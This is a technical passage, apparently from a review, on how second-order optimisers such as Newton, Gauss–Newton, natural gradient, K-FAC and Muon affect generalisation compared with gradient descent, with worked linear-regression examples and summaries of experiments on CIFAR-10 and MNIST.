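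With more examples than features, K cannot become the identity, but whitening still removes information. Wadia and colleagues counted how many numbers are enough to determine the distribution of the network's predictions. Raw data need nd − d(d − 1)/2, as long as n is well above d, while whitened data need at most (n − d)d. The difference is d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in F. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, that is 4.7 million numbers, or 62% of the raw-data total with 4,000 images but only 3% with 50,000. Wadia and colleagues therefore expected whitening to do minimal harm once n is much larger than d.

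### A Newton step is a gradient step on whitened data

For a linear model f(x) = Wx with loss ½‖WX − Y‖², where Y holds the labels, the Hessian is F. A Newton step multiplies the gradient (∂L/∂f)Xᵀ by F⁻¹, so the prediction on any input x changes by

−η(∂L/∂f)XᵀF⁻¹x.

If plain gradient descent trains the same model on whitened inputs, the prediction changes by

−η(∂L/∂f)XᵀMᵀMx.

When F is invertible, whitening means MFMᵀ is the identity, so MᵀM = F⁻¹. The two changes are therefore equal, and if the two models start with the same predictions, they agree at every step. *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (2012) had already linked natural gradient to whitening, and Wadia and colleagues added the consequence for generalisation.

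Yoshida and Nitanda extended the K theorem to preconditioned nonlinear networks. If a matrix P preconditions the weights of each first-layer neuron, and the initial weights are isotropic in a sense matched to P, the inputs matter only through XᵀPX. When P = F⁻¹, XᵀPX is the sample matrix of the whitened data.

In least squares, however, the information is not permanently lost. As in the earlier example, Newton's method and gradient descent reach the same weights if both start at zero and run to convergence. Whitening with the training inputs alone doesn't change the final predictions either. The optimisers differ only during training, which matters if training stops early, as it often does because developers commonly keep the weights that gave the lowest loss on validation data.

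### Large components first

Let wᵢ be the model's weight along component i, and wᵢ* its value at the best fit to the training data. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

wᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) wᵢ(0) + (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) wᵢ*,

where t is training time. Components with large eigenvalues converge first. Whitening sets every λᵢ to 1, as does Newton's method, so all components converge together.

Suppose a model has two components, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, and their true weights are 1 and 0, so only the first affects the label. Noise in the training labels has moved the best-fit weights to 1 and 1. Both optimisers start with both weights at zero.

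| | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.01 | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent at t = 5 | 0.993 | 0.049 | 0.00007 |
| Newton at t = 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.0099 |
| Either method at convergence | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up the squared error in each weight multiplied by λ, since errors along a component matter in proportion to how much the inputs vary along it. At t = 5 gradient descent has learned the signal and hardly any of the noise, and its error is about 140 times smaller than Newton's. The two weights in Newton's method are equal throughout, so it can't suppress the noise without suppressing the signal, and its lowest error at any stopping time is 0.0099.

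If the signal is in the small component, Newton's method has the advantage instead. It learns 95% of that component by t = 3, whereas gradient descent takes until t = 300.

Early stopping is thus a form of implicit regularisation, and *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares it with an explicit form, ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty to least squares. With a penalty of strength 1/t, ridge regression multiplies each fitted weight by λ/(λ + 1/t), while gradient descent stopped at time t multiplies it by 1 − e^(−λt). For the small component at t = 5, these factors are 0.048 and 0.049. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with this penalty. Both methods shrink small components most, whereas Newton's method stopped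 early shrinks every component equally.

Whether that preference is useful depends on the data. Yoshida and Nitanda trained a two-layer network on 200 noisy examples with ten input features, using full batches and preconditioning the first layer with powers of F. Gradient descent had a lower test error than preconditioning with F⁻¹ when the signal lay in the one high-variance direction, and a higher test error when it lay in the one low-variance direction.

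They found a similar reversal with standard optimisers on MNIST digits, after adding a faint noise pattern specific to each class. All the optimisers scored almost perfectly on validation images made the same way. Gradient descent did better than the second-order methods, including K-FAC, when the noise pattern no longer matched the label. The second-order methods did better when the digit no longer matched and only the noise was informative.

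### Why model size enters

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but very wide ones can behave almost as if they were. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that in the limit of infinite width, gradient descent trains a network like its first-order expansion around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

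Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) acts as a fixed feature of the input. Wadia and colleagues argue that Newton's method with slight damping also trains a very wide network as if it were a linear model in these features. The relevant d is then the number of parameters, not the number of pixels.

The theory predicts that whitening CIFAR-10 images does the most harm with up to about 3,072 examples. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network that Wadia and colleagues tested has about 10.2 million weights, so if it were wide enough for the linear approximation, Newton's method could do harm with up to roughly 10 million examples. More data would not prevent this harm if the model grew at the same rate. Over-parameterised networks are where the theory predicts the most harm, though the linear approximation still implies that Newton's method and gradient descent reach the same result at convergence.

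The prediction applies only in the lazy regime, where a network's internal features hardly change, and a wide network need not be in it. In *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width*, Ishikawa and Karakida (2023) worked out how to scale the initial weights, learning rates and damping so that K-FAC and Shampoo learn features at any width. If the last layer's weights start at zero, SGD still learns features from the second step on, but K-FAC can reach a solution with fixed features in a single step.

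### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Wadia and colleagues first tested linear models on 512 features that an untrained convolutional network computed from CIFAR-10 images. They used between 128 and 5,120 training images and measured test error when validation error was lowest. Newton's method on the raw features behaved exactly like gradient descent on whitened ones. Whitened models reached their best error sooner, but that error was higher than with gradient descent on the raw features. With long enough training, the difference disappeared. Computing M from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images helped only slightly, so a poor estimate of F from a few images can't be the main cause of the higher error.

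They then used SGD to train fully connected networks (MLPs) to 99.9% training accuracy. With full whitening, test accuracy stayed at chance until the dataset had more than 3,072 images, the number of input features. Whitening with only the training images gave better results, but they were always worse than with raw data. A 20% gap remained at the largest dataset size, which had more than ten times as many training examples as features. On large datasets, training on whitened data took about a hundredth as many epochs as training on raw data.

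All the MLPs were trained to the same accuracy, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the gap. The gap is surprisingly large given that whitening removes only about 3% of the numbers at that size. This may be because the numbers in F are unusually important, but tuning could also contribute. Wadia and colleagues used the same learning rate for raw and whitened data, and the dispute over Adam showed how much a ranking of optimisers can depend on such choices.

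The theorem assumes that the first layer is fully connected and isotropically initialised. A wide ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, met neither assumption, but whitening still lowered its accuracy in full-batch training on up to 40,960 images. Accuracy began to recover before the number of images reached the input dimension. Wadia and colleagues attribute this early recovery to knowledge about images built into the architecture.

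The direct test of a second-order optimiser on a neural network used a small convolutional network, trained on 10 to 10,240 raw images with either gradient descent or undamped Gauss–Newton. Both optimisers used full batches, seven initial learning rates and five random seeds. On 10,240 images, Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps gradient descent needed to reach its own. At those points, Gauss–Newton had a lower training loss than gradient descent but a higher test loss. Neither minibatch noise nor a failure to fit the training data can explain that result. It is good evidence that preconditioning can harm generalisation, though only for one small network (a later section covers exact Gauss–Newton at larger scale).

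### Damping reverses the result

In the same paper, Wadia and colleagues found that a damped version of Gauss–Newton could outperform gradient descent. They replaced the Gauss–Newton matrix B with (1 − γ)B + γI, where I is the identity, so that γ = 0 is pure Gauss–Newton and γ = 1 is gradient descent. On 10,240 images, training with every value of γ below 1 reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent. With γ near 0.5, the test loss was also lower than with gradient descent.

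The linear model suggests why. With this damping, a component with eigenvalue λ converges at the rate λ/((1 − γ)λ + γ). For γ = 0.5, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give rates of about 2, 1 and 0.02. Under gradient descent, each of these components would converge 100 times faster than the next. Damped Gauss–Newton cuts the first ratio to about 2 but the second only to about 50. It therefore speeds up learning among the large components, while the smallest, which may be mostly noise, are still learned late.

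Wadia and colleagues suggest that information about the relative sizes of the large components was harmful on this dataset, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't formally cover damping. Whitening itself shows the same pattern. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that pure whitening harmed both ordinary and infinitely wide networks, while a damped version improved both once its strength was tuned. Wadia and colleagues' theory is strongest for undamped Newton, which they note is rarely used in practice.

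### The order of learning in deeper models

In least squares, the order of learning matters only if training stops early, but in deeper models it can also affect the final solution. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with a simplified Muon that has no momentum. They began with two-layer linear networks, which multiply two weight matrices. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns one component at a time, strongest first, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s. Simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed and finishes each in time proportional to √s. A component a hundredth as strong as another therefore takes 100 times as long to learn with gradient descent, but a tenth as long with simplified Muon.

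They then trained a linear network in which seven input sources and seven output sources shared one hidden layer. The task was the same for every pair of sources, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Both optimisers fitted those pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the other pairs, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised each training pair separately, and more training could not close that gap. Another experiment added a pixel to each MNIST digit that indicated its label. SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon when it was faint and more when it was bright, so learning the strongest feature first was not always an advantage.

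Other optimisers change the order in different ways. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) analyses K-FAC in deep linear networks whose layers start out aligned with the target. Without damping, K-FAC removes the extra delay that depth imposes on small components, but larger components still reach any given size first. Damping sets a threshold below which gradient descent's slow learning returns.

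Minibatch noise can also restore the order by changing what a preconditioner does. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that when noise is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average step becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again, and stronger components come first.

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, explain the poor results of Gauss–Newton differently. They argue that the method stays close to the lazy regime and learns few new features. They trained a network on MNIST from enlarged starting weights, which prolong that regime. Damped Gauss–Newton shortened the delay before the network began to generalise, but its final test accuracy was lower than that of first-order methods. Switching to AdamW after 2,000 steps brought test accuracy up to the first-order level or above, so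 the early preconditioned steps had not permanently prevented the network from generalising.

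## Natural gradient in over-parameterised regression: when it helps and when it hurts

Wadia and colleagues showed how a full curvature matrix can harm generalisation, but in least squares the harm disappears if training runs to convergence. Amari and colleagues studied what happens at convergence when the curvature matrix comes from more than the training inputs. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, they calculated the error on new data exactly and found that either natural gradient or gradient descent can do better. Noisy labels favour natural gradient, as does a signal in features that vary little, and the opposite conditions favour gradient descent.

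The model has d parameters and is trained on n examples, with γ = d/n > 1 (the previous section used γ for a damping weight). The rows of X are the training inputs, and y holds their labels, each equal to the true rule's output plus noise of variance σ². Training starts with all weights at zero and uses full batches, a fixed, positive definite preconditioner P, and no explicit regulariser.

### Which fit the preconditioner selects

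The end point of this training is w = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y, as the opening section stated. It follows in three steps.

1. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n, so every step adds PXᵀ times some vector. The weights therefore always have the form w = PXᵀa, where a has one entry per training example.
2. Each step multiplies the training errors Xw − y by the matrix I − ηXPXᵀ/n. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, XPXᵀ is positive definite, and the errors shrink to zero for any small enough η.
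3. Once the errors are zero, XPXᵀa = y. Solving for a gives the end point.

Any other perfect fit equals w + v for some v with Xv = 0, because both fits make the same training predictions. Then vᵀP⁻¹w = vᵀXᵀa = (Xv)ᵀa = 0, so the cross terms vanish and

(w + v)ᵀP⁻¹(w + v) = wᵀP⁻¹w + vᵀP⁻¹v.

The last term is positive unless v is zero, so w is the only perfect fit with the smallest norm weighted by P⁻¹.

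This argument applies only when P multiplies the gradient linearly. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, analysed nonlinear transformations such as gradient clipping, which caps large gradients. They proved that, under their assumptions, full-batch training still converges to a solution that fits the data perfectly, but the step size generally affects which solution it reaches. No single norm then describes which solution that is, though they bounded how far the weights move by a constant times how far they move under gradient descent.

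### Small weights or small outputs

Gradient descent has P = I, so it finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Natural gradient has P = F⁻¹. For a linear model with squared error, the Fisher matrix F is the average of xxᵀ over the data distribution, so the weighted norm is

wᵀFw = average of (wᵀx)².

This is the mean squared prediction on new inputs, so natural gradient finds the perfect fit whose predictions are smallest by that measure. In the earlier one-example regression, P = diag(1, 1/4) is the natural-gradient choice if the two features are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 4.

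Small outputs help when labels are noisy. Every perfect fit reproduces the noise in the labels, but natural gradient changes the function mainly near the training inputs, so the noise does less damage elsewhere. Amari and colleagues saw the same contrast in a two-layer network of 50 ReLU units, where gradient descent changed the parameters little, while natural gradient moved them further but changed the function less. They caution that wide networks trained with natural gradient are less likely to stay in the lazy regime.

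### Sample and population Fisher matrices

The matrix F above averages over the whole data distribution, which makes it the population Fisher matrix. An optimiser that sees only the training inputs can compute only the sample Fisher matrix, XᵀX/n. With more parameters than examples, the sample matrix has no inverse, so practitioners add damping. Leaving out the factor 1/n, the identity

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

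then shows that the weights remain a combination of the training inputs, as they do under gradient descent. The sample Fisher matrix therefore changes the path but not the end point, whatever the damping. A pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues, has the same result. The population matrix generally takes the weights outside the combinations of training inputs, so it does change the end point.

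Many claims about natural gradient hold for only one of these matrices. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, analysed the sample matrix in wide two-layer ReLU networks with only the first layer trained. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, a natural-gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ times the training errors. To first order, the outputs change by J times that, which is −η times the errors, so all the errors shrink at the same rate and almost vanish in one step when η is near 1. Gradient descent's convergence rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, and its known guarantees required a learning rate of order 1/n for n training examples.

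Zhang, Martens and Grosse also proved that the faster convergence doesn't worsen the generalisation guarantee. The main term of their bound on test loss is √(2yᵀG⁻¹y/n), where G is the infinite-width limit of JJᵀ, and the known bound for gradient descent has the same form. Equal upper bounds don't prove equal test losses, but we would expect equal losses here because the proof keeps the network close to its linear approximation, in which natural gradient with the sample matrix reaches the same solution as gradient descent. The proof also requires a width that grows at least as n⁴, which is a trillion for 1,000 examples, so the theorem does not cover networks of practical size.

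The Fisher matrix F doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabelled inputs can bring its sample estimate closer to the population matrix. Amari and colleagues proved that with N unlabelled inputs and d parameters, where N > d, the resulting errors in bias and variance shrink like √(d/N). A linear model with a million parameters would therefore need well over a million unlabelled inputs to make these errors small.

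Hessian-free optimisation typically uses the exact curvature matrix computed on the training examples, and solves for the step without storing that matrix. K-FAC estimates far fewer numbers per layer, so it may approximate the population matrix better if its independence assumption is accurate. Amari and colleagues suggested that this difference could make the two kinds of method generalise differently, but left the question to future work.

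Adam and SOAP build their preconditioners from minibatch gradients. If the full gradient is μ and single-example gradients have covariance Σ, the average outer product of a minibatch gradient with itself is μμᵀ + Σ/B, where B is the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) points out that averaging over time doesn't remove the Σ/B term. The batch size therefore affects the preconditioner as well as the noise in each step.

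### Two sources of error

The rest of the theory uses the population matrix. The end point is linear in y, so its expected squared error on new inputs splits into variance, which comes from fitting the label noise, and bias, which is the error that would remain with noiseless labels because n examples can't determine d weights.

With P = F⁻¹, the variance simplifies to σ² times the trace of (ZZᵀ)⁻¹, where the rows of Z are the training inputs rescaled to vary equally in every direction. For Gaussian inputs its mean is σ²n/(d − n − 1), which approaches σ²/(γ − 1) as n and d grow together. Amari and colleagues proved that no other preconditioner in the broad class they considered gives a lower variance. If preconditioning leaves some directions stronger than others, the noise is spread over effectively fewer directions and the variance rises.

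In their formula, natural gradient's bias is 1 − 1/γ times the variance of the signal, the part of the label that the true rule determines. This is because all d directions look alike after the rescaling, and n examples cover only a fraction n/d = 1/γ of them.

| γ | Parameters for 1,000 examples | Lowest possible variance | Natural gradient's bias, as a share of signal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
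| 1.1 | 1,100 | 10σ² | 9% |
| 2 | 2,000 | σ² | 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.11σ² | 90% |

With γ = 1.1, the model has few parameters beyond those it needs to fit the data exactly, so passing through noisy labels badly distorts the fit. With γ = 10, the noise hardly matters, but natural gradient misses most of the signal. Gradient descent can have a much lower bias at large γ if a few very strong features carry the signal.

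The location of the signal matters only for gradient descent. Suppose γ = 2, half the features have variance 1.8 and the other half 0.2, and the signal has a total variance of 1. The formulas then give these biases:

| Where the signal lies | Share from weak features | Bias, gradient descent | Bias, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong features only | 0% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| True weights of equal typical size | 10% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
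| Both halves contribute equally | 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Weak features only | 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Amari and colleagues call the signal isotropic when all the true weights have the same typical size, as in the second row. Gradient descent then has the lowest possible bias. Natural gradient is optimal in the third row, where the typical squared weight is inversely proportional to the feature's variance. The two methods perform equally well when a quarter of the signal comes from the weak features. In the last row, gradient descent does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1, because it fits the labels using strong features that are unrelated to them.

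Among preconditioners P that share F's eigenvectors, the one that minimises the bias equals the covariance of the true weights. For this P, the fit with the smallest P⁻¹ norm is also the most probable one if the weights come from a Gaussian with that covariance. The covariance is usually unknown before training, so the bias theorem gives no general reason to prefer either method.

Label noise adds a variance term to these errors. In the same example, the variance is 1.67σ² for gradient descent and σ² for natural gradient. With an isotropic signal, the total errors are 0.30 + 1.67σ² for gradient descent and 0.50 + σ² for natural gradient, so natural gradient has the lower error once σ² exceeds about 0.3.

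A model that can't represent the true rule has a similar problem, because the part it can't represent acts like noise. Amari and colleagues proved this for labels that also depend linearly on features missing from the model's inputs. If those features' contribution to the labels has variance τ², it adds 2.67τ² to gradient descent's error in the example and 2τ² to natural gradient's. In simulations, a quadratic term missing from the model had a similar effect.

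### Damping and early stopping

Damping the population Fisher matrix does change the end point. In the example, gradient descent weights the gradients of weak and strong features equally, while natural gradient weights the weak ones nine times as heavily as the strong ones. Adding λ = 0.6 to the eigenvalues of F before inverting reduces this ratio to 3, with multipliers of 1/0.8 for weak features and 1/2.4 for strong ones. For an isotropic signal, the bias is then 0.35 and the variance is 1.15σ². At σ² = 0.3, damped natural gradient has a total error of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for both gradient descent and undamped natural gradient.

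Raising F to a fractional power has a similar effect, and the power −1/2 resembles the square root in Adam's denominator. Amari and colleagues proved that, with an isotropic signal, moving from gradient descent towards natural gradient by either method steadily lowers the variance but raises the bias over at least part of the range. The best compromise gets closer to natural gradient as the labels get noisier.

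Early stopping also trades bias against variance. For every preconditioner P in the analysis, the variance grows throughout training, so stopping early reduces it. Gradient descent benefits more because its variance at convergence is higher. In simulations with an isotropic signal, gradient descent had lower error than natural gradient when each was stopped at its best time, even when the model was badly misspecified and natural gradient had lower error at convergence. When the weak features carried enough of the signal, natural gradient had lower error with early stopping too.

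Preconditioning can also improve SGD's implicit regularisation. *Improving Implicit Regularization of SGD with Preconditioning for Least Square Problems* (2024) shows that a suitable preconditioner lets SGD consistently match ridge regression on least-squares problems.

With the right stopping time, damped natural gradient can also reach a low test error in far fewer steps than gradient descent. Amari and colleagues proved this for kernel regression, which fits a function built from a possibly infinite set of features. With n training examples, damped natural gradient reaches the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors, in about log n steps. Gradient descent needs about n^(2rs/(2rs+1)) steps, where r measures how smooth the target is and s measures how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall. For r = 1/2 and s = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so with a million examples gradient descent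 takes about 10,000 steps and damped natural gradient about 14, ignoring constants.

This result needs the population covariance of the kernel features. Amari and colleagues cite a bound under which nˢ log n unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. In this example, that is more than n² inputs. The theory also predicts that rougher targets need less damping. Simulations with 1,000 examples agreed, but Amari and colleagues described the trend as fragile and sensitive to the settings.

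### Tests on neural networks

To test the theory on networks, Amari and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU student networks to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. They split the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets in half, trained the teacher on one half, and used its outputs as the students' labels on the other. This let them control the label noise and the difficulty of the function the students had to learn. They trained the students with full batches, so there was no minibatch noise. With both methods, they continued training until the training error was below 0.2% of its initial value.

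Natural gradient used Hessian-free optimisation with very little damping and estimated the population Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images, which could include shifted or mirrored copies of the originals. The experiments varied one factor at a time:

- **Label noise.** Teacher and student both had 80 hidden units, and the student trained on 1,024 examples. As the noise increased, both methods got worse, but gradient descent did so faster.
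- **Misspecification.** The teacher was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. The longer it had trained, the harder its outputs were for the small student to represent, and natural gradient eventually did better.
- **Misalignment.** The teacher was a copy of the student's starting weights, perturbed in a direction given by Fʳ. Lowering r from 0 towards −1 puts more of the signal in weak directions, and natural gradient overtook gradient descent as r fell.

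The experiments also supported the distinction between the two Fisher matrices. With fewer unlabelled images, the estimate of the population matrix came closer to the sample matrix, and the test error moved towards gradient descent's, especially with very noisy labels. At some noise levels, a damped or fractional preconditioner did better than both gradient descent and natural gradient descent.

These tests are good evidence that preconditioning can improve the solution itself, at least in small networks. The misalignment test is the weakest, because Amari and colleagues call its analogy with the linear model rather superficial and found the effect hard to observe in practical training on real data. Preconditioning's advantage under label noise depended on training to near-zero error. When they compared the optimisers at their best stopping times on CIFAR-10, gradient descent did better at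 every noise level.

### Why whitening seems to give the opposite answer

Wadia and colleagues connected Newton's method to whitening and concluded that it tends to harm generalisation. Amari and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the setting. The results are compatible for least squares because they concern different stopping times and curvature matrices.

| Curvature matrix from | Stopped early | Trained to convergence |
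|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Worse than gradient descent if the signal is in strong features | Same solution as gradient descent |
| Whole data distribution | Gradient descent has the lower bias if the signal is isotropic, natural gradient if weak features carry enough of it | Lowest variance, with more or less bias than gradient descent |

In their Newton and Gauss–Newton experiments, Wadia and colleagues computed curvature from the training data and stopped training early, so these experiments belong in the upper left cell. Amari and colleagues' main theorems belong in the lower right cell.

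Wadia and colleagues found that full whitening, which also uses the test images, gave chance accuracy only when the dataset was no larger than the number of input features. That is too few inputs for Amari and colleagues' estimate of the population matrix, which requires more inputs than parameters. With so few inputs, whitening makes every test image orthogonal to every training image, which the true population matrix would not do. Natural gradient with the true matrix still learns a share 1/γ of the signal. That share goes to zero as γ grows, which fits Wadia and colleagues' prediction that over-parameterised models can lose the most.

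The reconciliation is exact only for linear models. In a network whose features change during training, even a sample-based preconditioner can change the final solution. Damping also works differently in the two papers. In least squares, damping the sample matrix can't change the final solution, so the benefit Wadia and colleagues found from damped Gauss–Newton must have come from the stopping time or the network's nonlinearity.

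### When the network learns its own features

The earlier experiment by Yoshida and Nitanda extends the comparison to feature learning. They preconditioned a network's first layer with powers of the input covariance, which they estimated from the 200 training inputs alone. Because the inputs had only ten features, this estimate is close to the population covariance. A preconditioner that acts on one layer's inputs can therefore behave like the population version even when the whole network is over-parameterised, as this one was with about 2,800 weights.

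They say that whitening mainly removes information about how strongly each direction varies. They found that the ranking of preconditioners reverses depending on the signal's direction, which agrees with the bias results of Amari and colleagues. AdaHessian, which preconditions with an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, followed the same pattern, except in one setting where training diverged.

The effect of label noise fits the theory less well. When the strongest direction carried the signal, more noise increased gradient descent's advantage, whereas the variance theorem suggests it should have helped the whitening preconditioner. Training length may explain the difference. The theorem assumes convergence, but Yoshida and Nitanda trained for a fixed 10,000 steps, which may have stopped gradient descent before it fitted all the noise.

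Yoshida and Nitanda also tested whether the learned features were useful for a second task. After training on the first task, they froze the first layer and refitted only the second layer, with the new signal at the opposite end of the covariance spectrum. The power −1, which corresponds to whitening, gave the lowest error on the second task in both cases, even though other powers usually did better on the first. A preconditioner that treats all directions equally can therefore be a poor choice for the current task but a good one for a later task whose signal lies in other directions. They argue that this is a reason to use second-order methods for pretraining, but their evidence comes from small synthetic problems, and they acknowledge having no formal proof for deep networks.

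## Exact and approximate Gauss–Newton training of image classifiers

The theory so far mostly concerns exact curvature matrices, while experiments on larger networks use approximations, which makes their results hard to interpret. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024), in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*, point out two confounds. K-FAC and similar methods ignore most interactions between parameters, so a bad result may come from the approximation rather than from the use of curvature. Most practical versions also add damping, which makes them behave more like gradient descent and may explain their good results. Buffelli and colleagues avoided the approximation by choosing a type of network for which an exact Gauss–Newton step takes little compute. With minibatches, the exact method did worse than Adam and eventually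 worse than plain SGD.

### How reversible networks make the exact step affordable

As before, J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, here for the current batch. Gauss–Newton looks for a parameter change δ that moves the outputs downhill, by solving

Jδ = −η × (gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs).

An over-parameterised network has many solutions δ, and the standard method takes the smallest. Finding it requires a lot of computing resources because J is so large. For 1,024 images with ten outputs each and a network of 147 million parameters, J has about 1.5 trillion entries and would take 6 terabytes to store at four bytes per entry.

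In a reversible network, every layer's input can be recovered from its output. Buffelli and colleagues split each layer's activations into two halves, a and b, and update them in turn:

a′ = a + W₁φ(V₁b)

b′ = b + W₂φ(V₂a′)

Here φ is a ReLU, W₁ and W₂ are trainable, and V₁ and V₂ stay fixed at their random initial values. Subtracting W₂φ(V₂a′) from b′ recovers b, and then subtracting W₁φ(V₁b) from a′ recovers a. The exact step uses this inverse as follows.

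1. Compute the desired change in the network's final outputs, and assign each layer an equal share of it.
2. Pass each share backwards through the inverse network to find how that layer's own output must change.
3. Solve for the change in W that produces this. A layer's output is linear in its W, so this is an ordinary system of linear equations.

The system has an exact solution if the activations φ(Vb) of different images are linearly independent. Buffelli and colleagues ensured this by giving each image 8,000 activations, far more than the 1,024 images in a batch. The step needs about as much memory as gradient descent, and a similar amount of computation if the batch isn't much larger than the layer width.

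Buffelli and colleagues built two of these networks, called RevMLPs. The one for MNIST digits has two blocks and 12 million parameters, and the one for CIFAR-10 has six blocks and 147 million. These totals match the sizes of the W matrices alone, so each network also contains about as many frozen random weights. For numerical stability, they discarded directions with singular values below about 1% of the largest when solving for W, so the step is not quite exact in practice.

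### Fast on a fixed set, stalled on minibatches

The first comparison used a fixed set of 1,024 images from each dataset, with all of them in every training step. Gauss–Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam or SGD, as theory predicts.

The second comparison used the full datasets in minibatches of 1,024. Gauss–Newton started well, but its training and test losses soon stopped improving, and Adam reached lower values of both. The effect was strongest on CIFAR-10, where even SGD eventually overtook Gauss–Newton. In a run of 1,000 epochs, Gauss–Newton never improved on the training loss it had reached after about 50, and its loss tended to rise after epoch 150.

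To find out why, Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on each minibatch just before and after the step computed from that minibatch. Gauss–Newton reduced this loss by a much larger percentage than Adam or SGD did, especially early in training. The difference lasted for 80 epochs, well after Gauss–Newton had stopped making progress on the full dataset. Each step therefore fitted the 1,024 images in its minibatch without helping much on the rest.

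The stall also appeared on CIFAR-10 without the 8,000-unit expansion, although the theory doesn't guarantee an exact step without it. Two regression datasets, on superconductors and wine, showed the same contrast between full batches and minibatches.

### Kernel and representation measurements

Buffelli and colleagues suggest that Gauss–Newton stalls because it stays close to the lazy regime and learns no useful features. They tested this in two ways on the CIFAR-10 network.

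The first measurement was of changes in the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, which describes how a gradient step on one image changes the outputs on another. The kernel stays constant in a fully lazy network. In these experiments, it changed very little under Gauss–Newton and SGD but considerably under Adam.

The second measurement used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score, to compare each layer's representations of the images with those at initialisation. The representations again stayed close to their initial state under Gauss–Newton and SGD but changed under Adam. Gauss–Newton's representations also closely resembled SGD's throughout training.

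Gauss–Newton moved the weights about as far as Adam did, while SGD moved them much less. Small weight changes therefore can't explain why the features changed so little under Gauss–Newton.

### Remedies that failed

Buffelli and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the stall:

- **Smaller learning rates** slowed training but did not remove the stall.
- **Weight decay**, with its strength tuned on validation data, had a minimal effect.
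- **Damping within each layer** worked slightly better than discarding small singular values, and adding random noise to the matrix before inverting it worked less well. All three versions still did worse than Adam.
- **Different starting weights** changed the results somewhat, with larger initial variance working better, but every version stalled.
- **Starting from a network trained with Adam** for 50 epochs led to a slightly lower final loss than using Gauss–Newton throughout. Training still stalled at a higher loss than Adam reached by continuing.

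After the opposite switch, from Gauss–Newton to Adam, training resumed and the loss fell below the level at which Gauss–Newton had stalled. Gauss–Newton had therefore not left the network permanently stuck.

### Does lazy training explain the stall?

The paper's title refers to poor generalisation, but much of the poor test result here comes from a failure to optimise, because the training loss itself stalled. In ordinary overfitting, the training loss is low and the test loss is high. A fair comparison of the solutions would require test results at equal training loss, which the minibatch runs never reached. In the full-batch image runs, Gauss–Newton did fit the data, but Buffelli and colleagues emphasise speed and don't compare the test accuracy of equally well-fitted networks.

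Laziness is also not enough to explain the stall. SGD's kernel and representations changed about as little as Gauss–Newton's, yet SGD kept reducing the training loss and eventually overtook Gauss–Newton. Gauss–Newton also stalled after the switch from Adam, even though it started with features that Adam had learned. Lack of feature learning may limit how well both methods predict new images, but something else must have stopped Gauss–Newton from fitting the training set.

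One candidate is how the method solves for δ. The standard solution is the smallest δ that produces the desired change in outputs, whereas the reversible method makes every layer contribute an equal share. Buffelli and colleagues proved that all such solutions give the same training loss over time when the steps are very small and the Jacobian's rows stay independent. They acknowledge that the methods might learn and generalise differently at practical learning rates.

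The regression example from the opening section shows that gradient descent with and without preconditioning can make different predictions on new data, even with tiny steps. With input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent finds the smallest change from zero that fits the label, which gives weights (1, 2). The preconditioned run finds (2.5, 1.25), the solution we get if we treat each weight as a layer that must contribute half of the prediction.

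Equal shares can also cause trouble with minibatches. Suppose a second training example has input (2, 1) and label 7, so that only the weights (3, 1) fit both examples. We alternate between the two examples during training, and each step fits the current one exactly.

| Error on the other example after | Smallest change | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| Step 3 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
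| Step 20 | 0.04 | 52 |

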